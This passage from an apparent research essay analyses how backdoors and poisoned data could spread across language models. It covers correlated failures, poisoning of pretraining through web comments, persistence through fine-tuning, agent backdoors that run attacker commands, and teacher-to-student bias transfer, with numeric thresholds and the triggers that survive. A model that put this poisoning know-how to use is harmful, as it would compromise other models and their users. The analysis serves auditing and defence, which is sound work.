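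Their own formulas show what would happen if the changes were identical. They analyse a network with two layers, whose output for an input $x$ is $W_2W_1x$. Training on poisoned data changes model $i$'s layers by $\Delta W_1^i$ and $\Delta W_2^i$. Apart from a small term that they leave out, this adds a backdoor component

$$B^i = W_2\,\Delta W_1^i + \Delta W_2^i\,W_1$$

Taking the first layer from model $i$ and the second from model $j$ gives

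$$B^{ij} = W_2\,\Delta W_1^i + \Delta W_2^j\,W_1$$

Li, Arora and colleagues prove that switching moves the output at least as far from the original backdoored models as averaging does, when the two possible switches are taken together. But if $\Delta W_1^i = \Delta W_1^j$ and $\Delta W_2^i = \Delta W_2^j$, then $B^{ij}$ is the same as $B^i$. Averaging also leaves identical changes as they were, so with either method the merged model has the original backdoor at full strength. This holds for networks of any depth, since replacing a matrix with an identical one changes nothing.

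Models that learned the same backdoor separately would have similar changes rather than identical ones. Switching might still break something in that case, but the experiments don't show whether it would.

### Programs written separately that fail together

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority's output counts as correct. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Some early experiments assumed this. They treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, so they could not have detected an error common to both.

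Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of an older, heavily tested program.

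Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. The difference was 100 standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The students hadn't copied from one another. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the common faults that the researchers first analysed all involved both universities. One of these faults occurred in checking whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the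 same places.

They also recognised that all 27 versions and the older program used to check them might share a fault. They thought this very unlikely, and pointed out that it would only strengthen their conclusion. But the experiment could not have detected such a fault, just as an auditor cannot detect a backdoor by comparing a model with others if they all have it.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim covered only one small program. They concluded that several versions together may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that the method is useless.

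Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independent work doesn't produce independent failures. They let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all possible programmers whose version would fail on input $x$. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

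$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta(x)]^2 + \operatorname{Var}[\theta(x)]$$

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of $\theta$, which is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. If some inputs are harder than others, versions fail together more often than independence predicts, no matter how carefully the teams are kept apart.

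The effect can be enormous. Suppose that half of all programmers write code that fails on the same 1% of inputs, and that nobody's code fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.5%. If failures were independent, five programmers' versions would all fail on about three inputs in a trillion. With the shared weak spot, they all fail on about three in ten thousand.

A backdoor is an extreme case of this. The share of models that produce the payload on prompt $x$, written $\theta(x)$, is close to zero on nearly every prompt, but jumps to roughly the share of models that have the backdoor when the prompt contains the trigger. If every model has the backdoor, $\theta$ is close to 1 on those prompts, and consulting more models doesn't help. Eckhardt and Lee describe this limit for software, where several versions are no better than one if they share every fault.

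### Language models that make the same mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the launch program experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The study combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting configurations produced a version that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently. Using a different agent or programming language didn't prevent these shared failures, and some versions from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. In the most common mistake, the program drew a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

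Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor version with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all the single-version failures, and voting is good at suppressing such a version. Voting did little about mistakes that versions shared. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because two versions with the same fault outvote a correct one. When models vote to produce a consensus reference, voting therefore removes one model's peculiarities much more effectively than it removes a backdoor present in most of the group.

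A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what the problem allows, the figure was 71.8%. Majority voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when one model wrote all five. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference.

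The pattern also appears outside code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they often gave the same wrong answer. In a set of 349 models, this happened 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. In another set of 71 models, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

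Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related. An auditor choosing reference models by company name would have counted them as independent.

### What ordinary mistakes can and cannot reveal about backdoors

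Choosing models from different families might seem the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much it helps when two models check whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept a false claim with probability

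$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With simple classifiers that read the models' activations, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly. The models made so many mistakes that they would often have been wrong together by chance, so reducing the correlation affected less than half of their shared mistakes.

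If backdoors are rare, correlation matters more for them than for ordinary mistakes. With a contamination rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, the same formula gives an independent part of 0.0001 and a correlated part of 0.00099, so about nine-tenths of the risk that both models are contaminated comes from what they have in common. Choosing less closely related models should therefore help more against backdoors than it did against ordinary mistakes, provided it lowers the correlation in contamination. Choosing models from different families doesn't guarantee that, since they may have learned from the same dataset.

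Gorbett and colleagues also prove a limit on what can be learned from agreement. Some errors can be detected without an answer key. For example, a model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. But if two models both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent. Without outside information about which statement is true, no statistic computed from those answers can distinguish this shared error from agreement on the truth. Assistants that all write the same faulty line after the same trigger are consistent in the same way.

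The evidence on ordinary mistakes is strong enough to reject independence as a default assumption about language models, but it doesn't show that the models share backdoors. Models may make the same mistake because they learned from the same text, or because the question is hard or has a plausible wrong answer. The students in the launch experiment made the same mistakes even though they had no shared training data like that of language models. A correlation of 0.3 in test errors is therefore not an estimate of $b$.

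A low correlation between the models' failures wouldn't rule out a shared backdoor either. Two coding assistants may fail on different programming problems and still have the same backdoor, because the problems don't contain the trigger. The value of $b$ depends on how often one poisoned source reaches several models and how often the backdoor survives the rest of their training.

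## Poisoned pretraining data that survives later training

Poisoned web text could account for a large part of $b$, the fraction of the contamination risk that models share. To do so, the text must get into several developers' pretraining data, and the backdoor must survive each developer's later fine-tuning on clean data. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately.

### One archive behind many datasets

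Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, has collected web pages since 2008 and provides the archive for free. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024) describes it as one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI since OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. Baack quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer as saying that it covers a very small part of the web. Developers who use the archive therefore start from the same partial selection of the web.

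Most developers who train on Common Crawl filter it first or use a dataset that someone else has filtered. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models, and 100% of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other public datasets. A poisoned page in Common Crawl could end up in all three.

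Graf and colleagues estimated how likely this is for text that a stranger posts in the comments under a web page. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{captured})$$

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the real comments in the archived copies with short poisoned questions and answers, which avoided tampering with live websites. After a standard tool had extracted the plain text from these pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments were still there. Finally, they applied Dolma 3's filters. General rules on matters such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the remainder, which comes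 to 5.5%. The overall probability is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents, so comments could in principle affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes.

The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that an attacker comments on every page with a comment system, but fewer than a quarter of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues surveyed accepted comments without an account. Many sites also block automated comments in ways that don't show up in an archived copy. In addition, 0.13% is the share of documents poisoned, not the share of text. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, so if a typical page had 750 words and one such comment, the poison would make up less than 0.01% of the text, compared with 0.1% in most of the training experiments described below.

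Placing text on other people's pages through advertisements does not work. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements, because browsers load advertisements only after the page itself.

There is also some direct evidence from the live web that planted text can reach pretraining data, a process Graf and colleagues could only simulate. Some website owners who object to AI training deliberately serve useless or false text to the programs that collect pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced text from three such sites and found 564 of their documents in Common Crawl. One page, which a program called Nepenthes had filled with meaningless generated text, was also in FineWeb. These documents contain no backdoors, and one page is far too little to plant one.

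The same researchers tested how well public filters remove such material. Code from Poison Fountain, a service that produces text and code with deliberate mistakes, passed one widely used set of filters 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. About two-thirds of the Poison Fountain code checked by hand was defective. The filters checked whether a file looked like normal code, not whether it was correct. Two developers using different filters may therefore both let through poison that looks normal.

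### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Early work on pretraining assumed that an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers counted it as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is to a language model, by 50.

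The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. A second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. Adding clean data is therefore a poor defence, at least against payloads this simple.

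Graf and colleagues combine this result with their own. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data, and most of those pages would have no comment section. This calculation treats a comment as equivalent to one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, but those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, far more than a 37.5-word comment. They were also largely gibberish, which filters might catch more easily than a fluent comment.

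The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the payload. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model run a harmful command on the user's computer. With 250 documents, none of their finished models produced the command. With 2,500, the most successful model produced it on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. The figure of 250 is well supported for backdoors that make a model output gibberish, but it isn't a general threshold.

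### When one poisoned crawl affects several developers

Whether two developers both end up with a backdoor depends on how much poison each of their filters lets through. Suppose that the crawl contains $N$ poisoned documents, that a developer's processing keeps a fraction $s$ of them, and that a backdoor forms once the training data contains $T$ of them. The developer's model then has the backdoor if

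$$N s \ge T$$

The processing that Graf and colleagues simulated kept about 4% of the inserted comments (0.719 × 0.055). The table compares this with a stricter hypothetical process that keeps 1%, and assumes $T = 250$ for illustration.

| Poisoned documents in the crawl | Left after keeping 4% | Left after keeping 1% | Models with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 120 | 30 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 400 | 100 | The first |
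| 50,000 | 2,000 | 500 | Both |

The difference between the filters protects the second developer only if the attack is medium-sized. A large enough attack affects both developers, even if few of the same poisoned documents survive both filters. Chance makes little difference at this scale. With 10,000 poisoned documents in the crawl, the first developer would get 400, give or take about 20.

Whether a developer collects poisoned data also depends on the date of the crawl. Common Crawl publishes separate snapshots, and a comment posted in March can't be in the snapshot from that January. Two developers who used different snapshots may therefore differ in their exposure, although many developers combine several years of snapshots and so share most of them. Large companies may run their own crawlers, which Graf and colleagues list as a limitation of their estimate, but those crawlers may still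 visit many of the same websites.

Whether developers rewrite their training data makes a bigger difference. Some use a language model to paraphrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, 65.3% of the pages still contained the claim that one company was better than another, but strings of random characters survived on only 1.2%. In a third test, a meaningless trigger preceded an answer to a harmful request. The content of the answer survived on 70.0% of the pages, but the trigger survived on only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore removed most of the examples that could have taught a model to link the trigger to the answer. An ordinary phrase used as a trigger might survive more often, but the test didn't include one.

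In one documented case, models from different companies reproduced the same error from web text, though it was there by accident. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, investigated "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that apparently arose when software digitising two papers from the 1950s joined words from neighbouring columns. They gave language models excerpts from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it.

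Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, Claude 3.5 knew the term too, which could be explained by the fact that many companies train on Common Crawl. This is an inference, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its training data, and the models could also have learned the term from scientific papers. Whatever the source, an auditor who used Claude 3.5 as a reference for GPT-4o would have seen the two agree and had no reason to suspect the phrase.

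### What is left after clean fine-tuning

An attacker must get poisoned data into the training set, and its effects must survive later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the second requirement in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, using five models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then did instruction tuning and preference training on clean data. To show that an attacker could supply that much, they cite an estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia's text is open to malicious editing. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the original OLMo models, so an attacker could poison almost 0.3% of that data through Wikipedia alone.

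They tried four attacks:

| Attack | Trigger | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Leaked more than a handcrafted attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Prefer a certain product or state a certain falsehood | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

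Three of the four attacks persisted, but one of those three has no trigger and so isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. That leaves two of three backdoors that persisted. The third was missing because the models had never properly learned it, not because fine-tuning removed it. Even before safety training, they couldn't give coherent answers to harmful requests. The backdoor that makes models output gibberish was much more robust, and persisted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Without the trigger, models with this backdoor produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

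Souly and colleagues got a very different result with their language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of what they call simulated alignment, and the ASR fell almost to zero. In a similar test on GPT-3.5, where they had added the backdoor after pretraining, 50 to 100 examples were enough to reduce the ASR substantially.

The content of those examples explains much of the difference. The payload was an answer in German, and each example showed a German question with an English answer, so the fine-tuning trained the model directly against the payload. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor would have such examples only by luck. Safety training might supply them for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because it contains many refusals. Such examples seem less likely to come up for the coding assistant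 with the trigger "velq-tarn-88". Thousands of examples of sound code would leave the model's response to that string largely unchanged, since none of them contains it.

### A backdoor that appears during fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues studied the most complete training process. They trained Qwen3-architecture models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with up to 0.1% poisoned data. They then used clean data for instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The payload is a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change that program at any time, even long after training has ended.

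They compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads, such as a message or a log file. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, here Anthropic, which its employees might type without any help from the attacker. They also compared two kinds of poison: example conversations that show the payload, and ordinary documents that describe it as normal practice. The documents worked far better. The table gives their results for the largest model, averaged over three training runs.

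| Trigger and measure | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least 1 of 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, single attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least 1 of 32 attempts | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

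The 92.7% figure is Pass@32, the share of prompts for which at least one of the model's 32 answers contained the payload. The researchers argue that this measure suits a deployed agent because the agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt figures are closer to the ASR defined earlier. The file path worked in about half of single attempts, and the rare string in about one in 55.

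The two measures together also show that the rare string worked on some prompts much better than on others. If every prompt had the same probability $q$ of success on each attempt, Pass@32 would be

$$1 - (1-q)^{32}$$

For $q = 0.018$, that is 44%. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes came repeatedly from a small group of prompts. An auditor who tried the right string on only a few requests could easily miss the backdoor.

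The controls rule out most other explanations. Clean models never produced the payload, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string prompts with the string removed. The poisoned models did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

However, some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the requests rather than the triggers. The file-path prompts asked for help setting up software, sometimes with a remote script, so downloading and running a program was a natural response. The rare-string prompts deliberately excluded such requests. Hu and colleagues don't report a control showing how the poisoned models answered the set-up requests when the path lacked the company's name.

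The same poisoned data produced backdoors of different strengths. Three models with 1.7 billion parameters shared an architecture and poisoned data but began training from different random starting points, and their final Pass@32 for the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. At 4 billion parameters, the range was only 87.9% to 96.7%. Models trained on the same poisoned crawl may therefore differ considerably in how often they produce the payload, and an auditor comparing them could find that difference if one has a weak backdoor. If the narrower range is typical of larger models, such differences become less common as models grow.

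### Does the effect grow or shrink with model size?

Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models. After all the training, Pass@32 for the file path was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they trained models on poisoned comments that praised one company over a competitor, for example Citroën over Renault. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to two sentences that were identical except for swapped names, and counted how often the attacker's choice got the higher probability.

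| | Poisoned comments | Agent backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Training tokens | About 40 per parameter | 100 billion at every size |
| Trigger | None | File path or rare string |
| Payload | A preference between two companies | A fixed command |
| Measure | Which of two sentences is more probable | At least one payload in 32 answers |
| Later training | Instruction tuning | Instruction tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning |
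| Final effect, smallest to largest model | 7.4 to 2.6 percentage points | 13.1% to 92.7% (file path) |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the comments shifted the base models' preferences by about 19 percentage points at every model size. Instruction tuning left about 40% of this shift in the smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest.

The absence of a trigger may explain part of the disagreement. A general preference can influence any answer about the two companies, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations has many chances to change it. A link between a rare trigger and a command affects the output only when the trigger appears, which it doesn't in clean data. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain such rarely used associations better, but didn't test this explanation.

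The two studies also tested their base models differently. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its poison but the fine-tuned model in a chat format, so the change of format could explain some of the apparent loss. Hu and colleagues tested the base model in a format it hadn't yet learned, which made the backdoor look weak at first and much stronger after instruction tuning.

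Neither trend is firmly established. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining shifts were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. A hundred times as much poison made no clear difference, and some of the remaining shift may be chance. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used similar product comparisons on models of up to 7 billion parameters and saw no clear relation to size.

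The agent backdoor's growth with model size comes from experiments that trained every model on the same amount of text. Hu and colleagues also did some single runs that gave larger models more text, as developers usually do. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the final Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Single runs are too noisy to show a trend, but these don't support steady growth.

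All these models are small by current standards. Even Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models were trained on only 260 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3. Many developers also train on carefully selected text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues note that the effect of this stage on poison is unknown. The experiments show that clean fine-tuning can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but they don't show how often one would survive in the largest models.

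### What the base model shows

The agent backdoor was hard to see before instruction tuning, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar chat format. Even the 4-billion-parameter base model's 30.2% average for the file path comes almost entirely from one run at 85.0%, since the other two runs were at roughly 1% and 4%.

An auditor who tested such a base model with the right trigger might therefore conclude that it was clean. Prompting it in a different format could reveal the backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations, and when they prompted one of their base models in the same conversational formats, it repeated a 50-token prompt exactly as the attack intended. But to choose the right format, the auditor would have to know what the poisoned text looked like.

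The backdoor's weakness in the base model can also help an auditor. In two of the three file-path runs, the base model produced the payload in fewer than 1% of single attempts, while every model produced it in at least 30% after instruction tuning. Comparing outputs could reveal this difference even though both models are poisoned. CleanGen compares the two models' probabilities as the suspect model writes its answer, so the auditor wouldn't need to know the trigger, which the attacker or an unsuspecting user would supply.

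But this might not work with CleanGen as Li, Xu and colleagues set it up, because they first fine-tuned their reference model on 2,000 examples. If the fine-tuning teaches the reference the chat format, it could also bring out the same backdoor there and shrink the difference between the two models. It is unclear whether 2,000 examples would be enough, since Hu and colleagues used about 140,000 for instruction tuning.

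Subtracting the weights is less promising. The link between trigger and payload was already in the base model, so it cancels as before, leaving only the changes from later training. Those changes made the backdoor usable, but the later training data contained neither the trigger nor the payload, so even a perfect interpretation of the difference would probably reveal neither.

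## Instruction datasets and base models that many developers reuse

Poison can also enter after web pretraining, through a public instruction dataset or a published base model. A poisoned dataset affects the models trained on it even if they have different bases, and a poisoned base affects the models built on it even if their developers fine-tuned them on different data. An auditor who chooses reference models that don't share one of these sources with the audited model may still choose models that share the other.

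### One dataset, several bases

An instruction dataset is only text, so it can teach the same response to a trigger to models with very different bases.

In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li, Liu and colleagues describe an early attack, published by Wan and co-authors in 2023, that chose its poisoned examples using gradients, which show how changing a model's weights would change its loss. The attacker therefore needed access to a model's weights. AutoPoison removed this requirement by having a language model write the poisoned answers. Virtual prompt injection then used a topic as the trigger, so that when the topic comes up, the model answers as if the attacker had added a hidden instruction to the prompt.

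Li, Liu and colleagues repeated several attacks on newer models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. AutoPoison did poorly, putting the attacker's brand name in only 4% to 7.4% of answers when 10% of the data was poisoned. It has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. Virtual prompt injection needed only 1% of the data to be poisoned, or about 520 of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset.

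The table compares virtual prompt injection with two other attacks. The triggers were the topic of Python programming, a Shakespearean quotation and a short phrase at the end of the request. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts for which the model produced the payload, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Model | Extra line of code (1% poisoned) | Complying with harmful requests (4.5%) | Command that downloads malware (16.6%) |
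|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0, 1.0 | 84, 78 | 90, 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5, 1.5 | 96, 10 | 20, 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Not tested | 82, 0 | 70, 35 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.5, 1.5 | 64, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Not tested | 56, 0 | 15, 0 |

The first backdoor took hold about equally well in all three models, across two families. They still wouldn't agree on every prompt. With attack success rates of 71.5% and 64.5%, the larger Llama model and the Qwen model must differ on at least 7% of triggered prompts. If the prompts on which they produced the payload were unrelated, they would differ on

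$$0.715 \times (1 - 0.645) + 0.645 \times (1 - 0.715) \approx 0.44$$

or 44% of them, compared with at most 3% of prompts without the trigger. A shared backdoor that works only some of the time can therefore leave a visible difference, provided the auditor happens to ask about Python.

The malware backdoor worked on 90% of triggered requests in the smallest Llama model and on none in the Qwen base model. The rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test prompts, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Raising the poisoned share to 50% brought all five models to 100%, but four of them then also produced the command on 70% to 100% of ordinary requests, which an owner would soon notice. Training models on the same poisoned data therefore doesn't guarantee that they will have the same hidden backdoor.

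Another of the repeated attacks was meant to make models speak negatively about Joe Biden. The original attack had done this in 44.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on its trigger topic, but in the new tests, none of the answers about Biden were negative and about 70% were positive. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the model that wrote the new poisoned data gave it a different tone from the original. All three models shifted in the same unintended direction, so their agreement came from the data rather than the attacker's aim.

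Later safety training can affect the backdoor differently in different models. After the harmful-request attack, the researchers trained each model on 50 examples of refusing such requests. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% in Qwen3 4B Instruct but rose from 82% to 88% in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 64% to 72% in the Qwen base model. With 50 test prompts, those increases are only three or four answers, so they show only that the backdoor survived. The 3-billion-parameter Llama base model stopped refusing anything, with or without the trigger. Only two of the five models still had a strong backdoor that stayed hidden without the trigger.

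A backdoor can make a model refuse harmless questions about a chosen subject. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained three Llama models and one Falcon model to do this for subjects such as lawyers or a political party. With 12% of the training examples poisoned, the models refused roughly 88% to 90% of questions on the subject and about 2% of other questions. With 2% poisoned, Llama 2 7B still refused 68% of questions on the subject, and the newer Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72%. The main experiments went through the data 100 times, far more than developers normally do, which probably strengthened the effect. An auditor might mistake such refusals for overcautious safety training, especially if all the reference models refused the same questions.

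### Answers written by one teacher model

Developers often have a teacher model write the answers in an instruction dataset. If the teacher has a hidden bias, models trained on its answers can pick up the bias, even if they belong to different families.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to favour a particular person, country or religion while answering ordinary Alpaca prompts. They then removed every answer that their filters flagged as mentioning or favouring the target. Student models trained on the remaining answers still tended to name the target as their favourite. With a Gemma 3 teacher, Qwen3 14B named Ronald Reagan in answer to 96% of suitable questions, Llama 3.1 8B to 74% and Gemma 4 12B to 6%. For Catholicism, the figures were 12%, 40% and 38%. Students of an unbiased teacher never named either. Which students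 gave similar results therefore depended on the target as well as the data.

Cleaning the data in different ways wouldn't reliably make the students differ. A filtering model that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked removed at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. After another model paraphrased every answer, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism in response to 44% of questions, compared with 64% when the researchers removed only a random tenth of the data. Paraphrasing had worked much better against the random strings that Graf and colleagues planted in web text. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate subtle patterns of wording with the target, which would explain why the bias survives paraphrasing and crosses between model families.

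They also made a version with a trigger, in which students favoured Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The trigger worked in all four models they tested, but it wasn't precise, because mentioning the United States had the same effect, only weaker. An auditor who happened to activate the trigger would see the same shift in any reference model that had learned from the same teacher.

These experiments used far more poison than the attacks described above. The biased teacher wrote every answer in most of the datasets and half the answers in the backdoored dataset. The share of poison also mattered more than the amount. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Souly and colleagues had found that the amount mattered more in pretraining. If the share matters at lower poison rates too, a developer who uses a teacher's answers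 for a small part of the training data will get a weaker bias than one who uses nothing else.

### Traits passed on through numbers

A trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiments, published in 2025, a teacher model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred only when both models came from the same base model.

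*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) showed that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way. The teachers, based on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The students started from the same base model and trained on about 90,000 of the teachers' number sequences, which contained no names or French. On average, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none of the prompts with a male name or no name. The teachers' attack success rate was 95.5%.

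Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which an ordinary downloaded dataset wouldn't contain. A student trained on only the numbers needed 4.5 million sequences, and its attack success rate reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training.

Even a weak copy of a backdoor could make a student a poor reference for checking its teacher. If these success rates matched the models' probabilities of starting an answer in French, CleanGen's score for the teacher would be 0.955 divided by 0.235, or about 4, well below its threshold of 20.

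Dubiński and colleagues tested whether an ordinary skill, counting letters, transfers between models with different bases. A Qwen student improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy after training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, no better than before. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on counting letters, so it was able to learn the task.

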